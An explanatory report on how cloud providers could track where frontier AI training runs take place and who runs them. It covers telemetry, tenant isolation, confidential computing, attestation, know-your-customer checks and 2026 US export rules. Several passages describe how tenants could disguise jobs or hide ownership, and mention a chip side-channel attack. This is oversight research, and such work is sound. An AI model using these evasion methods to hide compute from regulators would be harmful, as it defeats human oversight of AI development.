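# What cloud providers can tell about where large AI training runs take place and who runs them

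## How large training runs are rented and who needs to know where they run

A cloud provider is a company that rents out computing hardware in its data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller artificial intelligence (AI) developers train their models mostly on hardware that such companies own. The provider therefore has records, which few others have, of who pays for the chips, which building they are in and how many hours they run. Some governments and researchers want to use those records to track the training of the most powerful models. However, providers design their services so that they do not see their customers' code and data, which limits what anyone can learn from the records.

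An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets the weights. Software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, works out how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts the weights slightly. It repeats this with new batches for a very large number of steps. A training run is this whole process for one model. Once it ends, the developer can use the model to answer users' requests, which engineers call inference and which leaves the weights unchanged. The same chips can do both jobs, so a building full of them doesn't prove that training happens there.

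Those chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's H100 GPU or Google's TPU. The size of a run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication or an addition. FLOP is an amount, unlike FLOP per second, which is a speed. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the useful operations each performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a large training run. At that rate, a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take one chip about 24,000 years. A hundred thousand chips would finish it in 87 days if none failed.

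OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in a roughly similar run. The company said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). The run lasted between 90 and 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026). The site has newer and faster chips than the H100, so Astra's total compute was probably well above the example's.

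Developers divide the training examples, and usually the model too, among the chips. The chips must exchange results throughout the run because none can start the next step until all have finished the current one, so one slow link delays the whole run. Large runs therefore need a cluster, which is many servers joined by a very fast network. Heim, Fist and colleagues wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) that training large systems required chips in the same physical place. That constraint has since loosened somewhat. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes training across several buildings and campuses as a growing industry focus, and cites Google's clusters around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, each of which includes more than one campus.

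### Ways of obtaining the hardware

The smallest unit a customer can rent is a virtual machine (VM), a software-defined computer that the customer controls, running on a physical server that the provider controls. The provider's hypervisor software creates VMs and divides the server's processors, memory and accelerators among them, so several customers, or tenants, can share one server without seeing one another.

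A customer with more work may rent the whole server. The provider can keep its hypervisor on the server or provide the server as "bare metal", without one. With bare metal, as Heim and colleagues explain, the customer is responsible for all the software, though the provider still controls the network. In a managed training service, by contrast, the customer supplies code and data, and the provider's software chooses the machines, starts the job and restarts it after a failure.

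Developers of the largest training runs take a dedicated cluster, lease a building or use a site of their own. Heim and colleagues treat dedicated, single-tenant infrastructure as the norm for large AI jobs. At this scale, "multi-tenant" therefore often means that several tenants share a data centre or network, each with its own servers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists three users for the Colossus 2 site: its owner SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic. At Lake Mariner, a site of the provider Fluidstack, it lists Anthropic and the Emirati company G42.

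Some tenants rent a data centre's entire computing capacity. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of the older Colossus 1 data centre, more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs drawing over 300 megawatts. Renting a virtual machine does not always mean sharing a server, either. According to Nvidia, Microsoft's first large cluster of Nvidia GB300 systems, built for OpenAI, is part of a virtual machine product line. Each rack joins 72 GPUs into a single unit.

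A developer that leases a building instead of renting a cluster may bring its own servers. The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, which had always rented from cloud providers, was planning to lease its own data centres. It has since signed about $530 billion of leasing deals, according to The Information's *The Attractive Economics Behind Anthropic Data Center Sprint*. A landlord who supplies only the building, power and cooling would know how much electricity the tenant uses, but would have no hypervisor or management software on the servers. If more developers lease this way, cloud providers will have less to record.

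Google and Meta own enormous numbers of chips, though not all of that capacity goes to their leading AI laboratories. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in AI chips. Some companies train their own models and also rent capacity to others, as SpaceX does to Anthropic and Google.

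A single training site can involve several companies. OpenAI trained Astra at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which is on Lancium's campus and has eight buildings developed by Crusoe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Oracle runs its cloud service in the buildings, and OpenAI is the customer. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* names the site, the Oracle cloud and the Nvidia GB200 hardware on which the company trained an earlier model, GPT-5.5.

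The companies divide the work differently again at a site in Milam County, also in Texas. SB Energy, in which SoftBank and OpenAI have both invested, is to build and operate the site, while OpenAI decides how to group and connect the accelerators, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. Before asking "the provider" what happens at a site, someone has to work out which of these companies holds the relevant records.

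### Four questions and the parties who ask them

Oversight of a large job involves four questions: who the customer is, where the machines are, whether the job is a training run, and how large it is. They need to be considered separately because the answer to one is often little help in answering the others.

At some sites, outsiders do not know who the customer is. Epoch AI's list of the largest AI data centres names no user for Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia, which had the computing power of about 84,000 H100s in spring 2026, or for CoreWeave's larger site in Denton, Texas. Oracle and CoreWeave have a name on a contract, but it may be the name of a reseller or a subsidiary, and sometimes it is the name of another cloud provider. Microsoft, for example, is the listed user of CoreWeave's Helios site and of a site in Sines, Portugal, owned by the provider Nscale. The owner of such a site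 may have no record of who rents from Microsoft in turn.

A provider knows where its servers are, but a training job can stop in one place and resume in another, and it can run across several buildings. The contract or billing address may also be in a different country from the chips.

Even at very large sites, it can be hard to tell from the outside whether a job is training. Anthropic is the tenant of Colossus 1, one of the largest single-tenant clusters in the world. It said the capacity would go towards serving its paying subscribers, so by its account the cluster was meant for inference, at least at first. Tom's Hardware reported that two finished buildings at Abilene were running training and inference side by side in March 2026. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference. Most of the research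 and training half may have gone to experiments rather than final training runs, as Epoch AI found for 2024.

The size of a training run also cannot be inferred from how much hardware the customer has. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to hardware equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A developer with one million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. An observer who knew only the total could not distinguish these from one enormous run. Epoch AI gives a similar caution about its data on individual sites, because a facility can run many jobs in parallel or its owner can partition it among users.

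An export-control agency mostly wants to know who the customer is and where the machines are, because a company barred from buying advanced chips might still rent them abroad. An AI regulator is more concerned with whether a job is training and how many operations it takes, since several laws impose duties for models trained with more than a set number of FLOP. States that signed a treaty on large training runs would want to know all four things about companies in one another's territory, where they would have the least reason to accept a company's word. The provider also needs information about its customers to bill them and obey sanctions law, and it may want to enforce terms of service that restrict what customers can build.

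### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues made the fullest case for using cloud providers to find out where large training runs take place and who runs them. They proposed that providers act as intermediaries between AI companies and the state, much as banks do when they check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments. They described four roles for providers and judged how feasible each was with the technology of 2024.

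| Role | What the provider does | Example | Feasibility, as judged in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects buildings, servers and networks | Keeping thieves from copying a model's weights | Adequate against opportunists, if customers also invest in security; not against expert, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeper | Collects and keeps high-level information on customers and their usage | Tracing who trained a model after it has caused harm | High; providers already keep many such records |
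| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their jobs match what they have declared | Comparing reported training compute with actual usage | Likely for identity, for recognising large jobs and for counting operations; not for details of code or data |
| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws access to hardware | Refusing capacity to a developer that lacks a required licence | High for a whole account; not possible for a single model without seeing code or data |

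The important distinction for oversight is between record keeping and verification. A record keeper only has to store the data its systems already produce, while a verifier has to examine that data and reach a conclusion. Heim and colleagues give the example of a rule that requires developers to notify the government before training a model above some threshold. A developer tells its provider that it is training several small models, all below the threshold. The provider compares this claim with the actual pattern of use and flags the case for investigation if the two don't match.

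It need not do more than that. The paper separates verification from enforcement, partly because a government may want to cut off a customer based on its own intelligence, and partly because a violation that the provider finds may call for a milder response than disconnection. Reporting to the authorities is a further step. Under this proposal, the provider would in many cases keep the information to itself until it received a warrant or some other legal demand.

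The argument for choosing providers is largely that few companies can host a frontier training run and each typically serves several AI developers, so a regulator would deal with only a handful of firms. Those firms could identify the relevant customers by the scale of their usage and leave everyone else alone. Rented computing power is also easier to control than exported chips, because a provider can withdraw access at any time.

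The scheme is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same company. Heim and colleagues include such companies so that a developer cannot escape the rules by calling its usage internal. But they concede that the company's cloud and AI development arms may have reason to collude, and that a regulator might then need whistleblower schemes or its own inspections. This risk applies to Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, three of the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates, wherever they train on their own machines.

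## What a cloud provider records and what tenant isolation hides

Tenant isolation, a set of technical and contractual barriers, normally keeps a provider from seeing its customers' code and data, and keeps customers from seeing one another. The provider can still tell that a job is running, because it can measure which machines a training run occupies, how much power the run draws and the traffic it sends across the provider's network.

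### Five classes of data

Heim and colleagues sorted the data a provider might use for oversight into five classes: customer details, billing records, cluster-level measurements, node-level measurements, and code and data. They asked whether providers already collect each class and how far a customer could falsify it.

Cloud providers already collect customer details, including the name, billing address, bank or card details and tax number that a customer supplies when it opens an account. These details also include data from its staff's logins, such as IP addresses, access times, device identifiers and language settings. A determined customer could fake much of this information, since most of it comes from the customer.

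Billing records show what hardware a customer requested and for how many hours they used it. The provider creates these records as it allocates machines, and Heim and colleagues judged them very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. However, the records don't show what the customer ran. A bill for 20,000 H100s over two months shows that the customer had enough hardware for a large training run, but they may have used it to serve a chatbot.

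Cluster-level measurements describe groups of servers, mainly how much power they draw and how much data passes between them. Providers already collect these measurements to monitor and maintain the service.

Node-level measurements describe a single server, or node, in a cluster. The main ones are how busy the accelerator's cores are and how fast data moves in and out of its memory. Heim and colleagues are less sure that providers collect these. In their overview, they write that providers "potentially" do and that some already do. Their more detailed appendix lists both measurements as already collected but difficult to obtain on bare metal. They say it is unusual for a provider to count an individual customer's operations at each numerical precision. AI software tends to use numbers with fewer bits than scientific simulations do, so these counts would help to tell the two apart. They would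 also come close to directly measuring how much computing a job had done.

A customer cannot falsify the provider's power meter readings, but it can disguise the job being measured, for example by using unusual number formats or deliberately running the chips below capacity. Heim and colleagues expect such disguises to waste money. They judge the loss of efficiency to be "substantial" for hiding a job's power draw and "moderate" for hiding the precision of its arithmetic, but they did not test any disguises.

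Cloud providers do not normally collect a customer's code and data. These are the program itself, the training examples and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses in advance, such as the batch size.

The findings rest on published research, six interviews with large and small commercial providers held between October 2023 and February 2024, and the privacy policies of Amazon Web Services, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Google Cloud, Lambda and Microsoft. These sources are good evidence that providers keep customer details and billing records, which they could hardly do business without, but weaker evidence about node-level measurements. A privacy policy sets out what a company allows itself to collect, which may be more than it does collect, and six interviews are too few to establish how common a practice is. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates and meters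 its hardware.

### Where the measurements come from

Whether a provider needs the tenant's help to get a measurement depends on where the measurement comes from. In-band measurements come from software running on the server's main operating system, so a tenant that controls that system also controls the measurements. Out-of-band measurements come from separate equipment that keeps working whatever software the tenant runs.

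*Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024) describes where an operator can measure a GPU cluster's power use. The researchers were working at Microsoft Azure and wanted to fit more servers into existing data centres. The equipment that supplies a row of racks reports the row's total power every two seconds. Each server also has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for supervising the machine remotely, which reports the whole server's power draw every one to five seconds. Reading a single GPU out of band took five seconds or more.

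Nvidia's in-band tool, Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM), was far faster, taking up to about ten readings a second. It also records much more than power, including the activity of the GPU's cores and memory and the traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server.

Patel, Gong and colleagues complained in *Towards Improved Power Management in Cloud GPUs* that the out-of-band interfaces for GPUs lacked detailed telemetry. Out-of-band measurement seems to have improved since. According to Nvidia's *Redfish API* documentation, operators can now collect power and performance telemetry from Nvidia's DGX servers, from the H100 generation to the GB300. They do this through Redfish, a standard protocol for communicating with management controllers. For GB200 systems, the manual for Nvidia's Mission Control management software lists measurements of electrical circuits, power shelves, cooling units,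 coolant leaks and NVLink, the fast connections between GPUs. These documents show what the hardware's owner can record, but a cloud provider may record less.

Network switches, which pass data between servers, are also outside the tenant's control. A provider can use them to record a description of each transfer without copying its content. In *LLMPrism*, Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for Huawei Cloud, showed how much these descriptions reveal. They built the LLMPrism system because engineers on a training platform could see which machines each tenant had rented but not which were working together, so it was hard to find out why a job had slowed down.

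LLMPrism uses only the start time, source, destination, route, size and duration of each transfer. It first groups GPUs that exchange data, on the assumption that they belong to the same job. Data that stays inside a server never reaches a switch, so this step can split one job into several groups. The software then merges groups that occupy exactly the same set of servers. On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, it found 19 training jobs from one minute of network records, and the tenants, who were internal to the company, confirmed the result.

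The software then works out the timing of each job. In a large training run, GPUs that hold different layers of the model pass one another small messages of constant size during a step. GPUs that hold copies of the same layers exchange much more data at the end of the step, when they combine their results and update the weights, so these bursts of traffic mark the end of each step. In a test with 1,024 GPUs, Jiang and colleagues compared the reconstructed timeline with the job's own logs and found an error of less than 0.3 per cent.

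A provider can thus use equipment that the tenant never touches to learn which machines a job runs on and how fast it is progressing. However, the published tests covered jobs that the researchers already knew to be training, so they do not establish that the method could distinguish a training run from other jobs that exchange data at regular intervals, such as weather simulations.

Placement records link all these measurements to a customer. The provider's scheduling software has to track which physical server each virtual machine runs on, and it may also use the server's history. *TAPAS* (2025) describes a scheduler that places GPU virtual machines according to past temperatures, power use and load. Its designers tested it with production records from a major cloud provider, so at least one provider keeps such histories. By linking these histories to an account, a provider could list a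 customer's machines hour by hour, with the power use and traffic of each.

A cloud provider may not keep detailed measurements of its GPUs for long. According to the survey *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026), monitoring 100,000 GPUs produces terabytes of measurements a day, enough to strain the systems that store them. That gives providers a reason to save only summaries. An investigator looking into a training run a year later might still find the bills but not the second-by-second readings.

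### Who controls the GPU driver

The most detailed measurements of a GPU come through its driver, the software an operating system uses to communicate with a device. Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, documentation for a cluster-monitoring system, describes software that queries the driver on every server, every ten seconds by default, and records measurements such as the share of time the GPU was busy. Whoever runs the driver can collect these figures, and who runs it depends on the type of service.

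Most clouds give a virtual machine (VM) direct use of whole GPUs, which is called pass-through, because it is almost as fast as running without a VM. According to Nvidia's *Using GPU Pass-Through*, only the driver inside the VM can then access the GPU, and its performance can be monitored "only from within the VM itself". Tools that work through the hypervisor, including Nvidia's own monitoring program, lose access. Patel and colleagues also describe the hypervisor as giving up all control of the GPU when it assigns the device to a VM.

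The Azure researchers faced this limit themselves. For their 2024 paper, Patel and colleagues got detailed GPU readings by running test jobs in virtual machines, as ordinary cloud users would. For Microsoft's production clusters, they relied on the two-second power totals for rows of racks.

Nvidia's documentation shows that a provider can install a hypervisor and still have no access to the GPU's counters if the virtual machine uses pass-through. Such a machine presents much the same difficulty as bare metal, which has no hypervisor. This corrects Heim and colleagues, who single out bare metal as the difficult case and suggest that a provider might take node-level measurements from the hypervisor where there is one.

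Newer GPUs also support an alternative to pass-through, in which the hypervisor stays involved and divides one GPU among several virtual machines. But Patel, Gong and colleagues found that manufacturers offered no detailed monitoring for this arrangement at the time, and a developer training a large model wants whole GPUs anyway.

On bare metal, the tenant usually installs the operating system and the driver, so the provider again has no access to the driver's figures. The provider can still take readings from the switches and the management controller. CoreWeave offers a different kind of bare metal, in which it runs Kubernetes (software that distributes programs across a cluster) directly on the servers and manages much of the system for its customers.

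CoreWeave says its monitoring product, Observe, shows the power and temperature of each GPU, the state of each server and the progress of jobs. It also shows traffic between each server and addresses on the internet, which could help reveal whether machines elsewhere were taking part in a run. The company tells customers, "You see what we see." The provider therefore has detailed GPU measurements on this service even though there is no hypervisor. Its access to them depends on who administers the software on the server.

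Managed services generally give the provider the widest view, because customers submit their work to software that the provider runs. Patel and colleagues note that a provider can see a model on a managed platform but not one in a customer's own virtual machine. For example, *L4* (2025) examines 428 reports of failed training jobs on a platform run by a large cloud vendor. It reports that the models had an average of 72.8 billion parameters (roughly the same as weights) and that the average job used 941 accelerators.

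Yet Jiang and colleagues say that platforms such as Amazon SageMaker and Google Vertex AI, which the L4 paper also gives as examples, let tenants conceal how many machines they use for a job and how they divide the model. The two accounts may be compatible, since a tenant whose job has crashed has good reason to give the provider details it would otherwise withhold. Patel and colleagues also report that even when a provider runs the AI service itself, its infrastructure teams tend to treat the virtual machines as black boxes. A regulator who asked those teams what a job was doing might get a less complete answer than the company as a whole could give.

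The table shows what a provider can observe without the tenant's help. The last row covers developers who lease a building and install their own servers, as Anthropic has planned to do.

| Service | Hours and placement | Power | Traffic between servers | GPU driver measurements | Code and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine with pass-through GPUs | Yes | By row and server; by GPU on newer systems | Yes | No | Not normally |
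| Bare metal, tenant runs the software | Yes | By row and server; by GPU on newer systems | Yes | No | No |
| Bare metal, provider runs the cluster software | Yes, often for each job | Yes, for each GPU | Yes | Yes | Not normally |
| Managed training service | Yes, often for each job | Yes | Yes | Usually available to the provider | The provider's software handles them; company policy limits who may look |
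| Leased building with the tenant's own servers | Building only | Total supplied to the tenant | No | No | No |

The largest training runs mostly use dedicated clusters on which the tenant runs its own software, so the provider is likely to have the least detailed view of the jobs that matter most to regulators. A tenant can agree to pass on the GPU driver's measurements, but if it administers the server, it could alter them first. The provider would then want to compare them with a measurement the tenant cannot alter, such as the servers' power draw. If the tenant reported that its GPUs were running at 5 per cent of capacity while the servers were drawing nearly full power, the provider would know that something was wrong.

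### How opaque a customer's job is

Many cloud engineers say providers can see much less of customers' jobs than Heim and colleagues suggest. In *Workload Intelligence* (2025), Huang, Parayil and colleagues call today's workloads "largely opaque to the cloud platform". They write that the platform typically receives only the type of virtual machine the customer wants and perhaps one extra fact, such as whether it may shut the machine down at short notice. In *Cloud abstractions for AI workloads* (2025), Canini, Benson and colleagues write that providers do not know how a tenant's machines communicate or what training settings the tenant has chosen, and that tenants do not know how the provider has laid out its network.

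Much of the conflict with Heim and colleagues comes from different uses of the word "opaque". The information that Huang and colleagues lack is mostly about what a customer wants or would tolerate, such as how much downtime is acceptable and whether the job could wait or run in another region. Metering can't show this, so the researchers asked the workloads' owners. Their 2024 preprint describes the survey, which covered the internal workloads of one major cloud provider. Owners responded for only 188 of 990 workloads, although those 188 ran on more than 400,000 virtual machines. Even within a single company, the people running the platform did not know these things and often could not find out by asking.

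The same preprint assumes that the provider can measure how hard customers' machines are working. One of its examples is oversubscription, which means putting more virtual machines on a server than it could serve if all were busy at once. A virtual machine is a good candidate if its processor use stays below 65 per cent for 95 per cent of the time and its owner can tolerate delays. The provider can measure processor use, but it has to ask the owner about delays or guess. Platforms already guess about many things, such as which machines are least critical when power runs short, and Huang and colleagues consider the accuracy of these guesses questionable.

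Azure's engineers used the term "black box" in a similar way years earlier. *Prediction-Based Power Oversubscription in Cloud Platforms* (2020) describes a system that limits the power of individual virtual machines when a rack approaches its maximum. The engineers had no access to customers' programs, so they could not judge the system's effect by how well those programs ran. The system still slowed virtual machines that do not serve users directly before those that do, so a provider can learn something about a machine's purpose without access to the programs on it.

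Canini and colleagues write specifically about AI jobs, so their complaint bears more directly on oversight. They say that providers lack, among other things, knowledge of how a tenant's machines communicate, but Jiang and colleagues largely recovered this from switch records. In that case the provider had the data and had not analysed it. Canini and colleagues also concede that the largest customers, those with thousands of GPUs, may already have special arrangements with their providers to manage placement, network locality and maintenance. A law on large training runs would cover these customers, and their providers probably know more about them than the general description suggests.

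The sources disagree mainly about whether providers can collect detailed GPU measurements. Heim and colleagues say that providers already collect them or easily could. The Azure engineers and Nvidia's documentation indicate that a provider cannot get them through the hypervisor once it has assigned the GPU to a tenant. The engineers have better evidence because they are describing how the product works, while Heim and colleagues were generalising from a few interviews. Newer management controllers may let providers collect more of these measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) goes further, claiming that virtualisation prevents anyone from attributing computing use or detecting that a customer has secretly changed what a GPU is doing. That claim is too strong when a tenant rents entire servers, because the provider knows who is renting them, how long the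 tenant has had them and roughly how much power they use.

### Confidential computing and attestation

Contracts and internal rules, rather than physical barriers, normally stop a provider from looking inside a virtual machine. The hypervisor controls the server's memory, so an employee with enough access could copy whatever the tenant's program keeps there. Heim and colleagues report that providers will access customer data without permission only if they need to do so to keep the cluster running or the law compels them, and that they generally audit employees' access.

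Confidential computing replaces this promise with a hardware barrier. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor cannot obtain, and a GPU that supports the feature also protects the data it processes. Engineers call the protected area a trusted execution environment. Intel and AMD build the feature into data-centre processors, and Nvidia has built it into its GPUs since the H100.

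A tenant that uses it no longer has to trust the provider's staff with its code, data or model weights. The tenant also gains some protection against governments, because the provider cannot hand over material it cannot read. For the same reason, an investigator with a warrant would get less from the provider.

Heim and colleagues considered whether a provider could recognise training by watching a server's memory for the changes that training makes to a model's weights. A developer would find these changes hard to avoid, but no provider could monitor them in 2024. Encrypted memory would make this even harder, unless the tenant agreed to run a monitoring program inside the protected area.

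Confidential computing hides little of what the provider measures elsewhere, because the provider still chooses the servers, supplies the electricity and carries the traffic. The provider therefore still knows where the job is running, how long it has lasted, how much power it draws and when data moves between machines. A switch needs a transfer's destination to deliver it, and can measure the size of an encrypted transfer as easily as that of an unencrypted one. Most of the information that LLMPrism relies on would therefore remain available despite encryption. In the table above, confidential computing mainly affects the column for code and data.

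These remaining signals can reveal enough to worry customers. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* describes an attack, GateBleed, that exploits the short delay when part of a chip wakes from a power-saving state. By timing such delays, an attacker could work out how a Transformer, the type of model most chatbots use, was routing data internally, and could learn about the private data behind it. Public clouds restrict access to hardware telemetry partly because of risks like this.

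This danger complicates the argument for using telemetry in oversight. Heim and colleagues present most telemetry as non-confidential, though they concede that some kinds of metadata could expose details of a customer's data. Finer measurements bring a provider closer to learning what tenant isolation is supposed to hide. A scheme that needs only the hours and average power of a few thousand servers would intrude much less than one that records every GPU ten times a second.

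Confidential computing can also support oversight through a procedure called attestation. Suppose a developer wants to prove that it used less than a set amount of computing without revealing how it trained its model. It first agrees with the verifier, which could be the provider or a regulator, on a program that will count the operations. When the program starts inside the protected area, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that would change if anyone altered the code. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.

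The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's published records and the fingerprint against that of the agreed program. If both match, the verifier has good reason to believe the count without seeing the training code or data. In principle, developers could use the same procedure to prove that they ran a particular safety test or excluded a particular dataset from training.

In 2024 this was still largely a plan. Heim and colleagues wrote that nobody had fully validated the techniques in production. Companies and non-profit groups were developing ways to audit finished models, but less work had been done on auditing the training itself. One published method for checking which data a developer had trained on required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier, which defeats much of the purpose. Attestation also shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer, and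 the verifier still needs to be sure that the agreed program counts every operation and cannot be bypassed.

Even a perfect attestation covers only the jobs that the developer chooses to attest. It proves that those jobs stayed under the limit but doesn't show what the developer ran on other chips. This is why *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* proposes telemetry as a complement to attestation. If a tenant rented 20,000 GPUs and attested to jobs that used 12,000 of them, the provider could tell from its own power readings whether the other 8,000 were busy. It could then ask the tenant what those GPUs were doing.

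## Identifying the company behind the account

A provider can trace power readings, switch records and bills to an account, but the company that opened the account may have done so for someone else. To find out who is behind a large job, the provider has to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify a customer's legal identity, owners and purpose before and during service. Cloud providers had less reason to check customers this closely until 19 November 2026, when a US export-control rule took effect that makes it hard for large data centres outside the United States to do without such checks.

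### The checks in order

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks for computing, modelled on those of banks. The US government would require the checks only above a certain amount of computing power, to spare developers far from the frontier, and would adjust that threshold as the technology changed. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold and report high-risk ones to the government, which would need staff able to run the scheme.

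The provider first establishes which legal entity is signing the contract. It compares the name and registration number with a company register, and confirms that the bank account paying the deposit belongs to the same company. These checks catch invented companies but not a real company set up last month purely to rent GPUs, so the provider also has to look at the company's age, staff and earlier business. If a firm with two employees orders 5,000 accelerators, it should be able to explain where its money comes from.

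The provider next identifies the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, often through other companies. KYC rules commonly require a customer to name anyone who holds 25 per cent or more. The provider calculates an indirect holding by multiplying the shares along the chain. Somebody who owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the tenant therefore holds 24 per cent of the tenant (0.6 × 0.4), just below the threshold. That person may still control the tenant, because a 60 per cent owner decides how the holding company votes, and a 40 per cent block often wins when the other shares are spread among many holders. Control can also come from a voting agreement, a loan or a right to appoint directors, none of which appear in a share register.

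Export controls depend heavily on where a customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, has its headquarters. A customer with a Singapore address and a Singapore bank account may be a subsidiary of a company in Hangzhou. Group accounts or shareholder registers would show this. But if any company in the chain is in a jurisdiction that keeps its register closed, the provider has to rely on documents supplied by the customer. A parent can also sell the subsidiary to a friendly investor and remain its only client, and the ownership records will then no longer show the connection.

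The provider then asks what the customer wants the chips for and who will receive the result. A start-up with no foreign owners may be training a model that a company abroad has commissioned and will own. The contract between the start-up and its client would show this, but the provider isn't a party to it. The start-up's accounts may help, since a client that pays for a whole cluster will provide most of the start-up's income.

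Many tenants sublet their capacity. Some are large clouds such as Microsoft, and others are smaller resellers that buy blocks of GPU time and sell them in smaller pieces. The site owner can learn who the final customers are only if its contract requires the reseller to run the same checks and share the results.

Any of these facts can change after the two sides sign, so the provider repeats the checks at intervals and whenever it notices something unusual, such as a new payer, a sudden jump in the number of chips, or staff logging in from another country. Login records can give a provider good reason to question the customer, but they are poor evidence of who the customer is, because many Singaporean companies employ engineers in China and anyone who wants to hide their location can route a connection through a third country.

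### The proposed rule of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making several of these steps compulsory. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, and to make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would also have had to report deals in which a foreign customer might train a large model that attackers could use against computer systems.

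The proposal based its identity checks on an executive order Donald Trump signed in January 2021, and its training reports on one Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order when he returned to office in January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The department could still have finalized the identity-check requirement under the older order, but it does not appear to have done so.

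KYC requirements came back through individual agreements instead. In its last days, the Biden administration had published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips that BIS never enforced. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the Trump administration still applied many of the rule's KYC requirements to particular countries or deals. In January, a licensing policy in the Federal Register (2026) set conditions for selling certain chips to China, including that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Such terms applied only to companies that wanted a licence.

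### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could apparently rent them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of AI chip importers as BIS tightened its controls on China, and how data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets that trade. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately while the agency collects comments.

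Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips to a data centre abroad if it knows the data centre supplies or will supply more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to or for restricted companies. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case.

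The BIS rule applies whichever foreign country the data centre is in, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. But the National Law Review points out that a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported, so the rule does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power there. The rule therefore restricts a Chinese company's use of a cluster in Johor but not its use of one in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered the customer in Virginia, at least where the provider was American.

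A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. Recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports monthly what it has shipped and to whom.

### Twelve million TPP in chips

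Export controls measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. It runs at half that speed on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so a restricted customer crosses the threshold of 12 million with its 758th H100.

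Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. The National Law Review puts the TPP of Nvidia's B300, which data centres were installing in 2026, at 54,000, so it takes 223 of them. Nvidia sells them in racks of 72. Three racks come to about 11.7 million TPP, so it takes four racks to reach the threshold. A single rack of 72 will be enough once each chip has a TPP above about 167,000, a little over three times that of the B300.

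These are small numbers for the industry. A restricted customer could cross the threshold by using less than 1 per cent of Oracle's site in Batam, Indonesia. At the same power per chip as Anthropic's Colossus 1 cluster, 758 GPUs would draw about one megawatt, whereas BIS's May 2025 guidance to exporters focused on data centres above ten megawatts. Even the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer import 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

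The threshold is also far below the computing capacity used for frontier AI training. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 758 H100s would take about 31 years to complete a run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days they would complete about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the run. BIS based the threshold on capacity, so on its face the wording treats a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for one night a week the same as one that keeps them busy all year.

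A provider can easily calculate a customer's computing capacity from the number and type of chips on their bill, without telemetry, but deciding which customers to count is harder.

### Customers' customers and data centres that cannot answer

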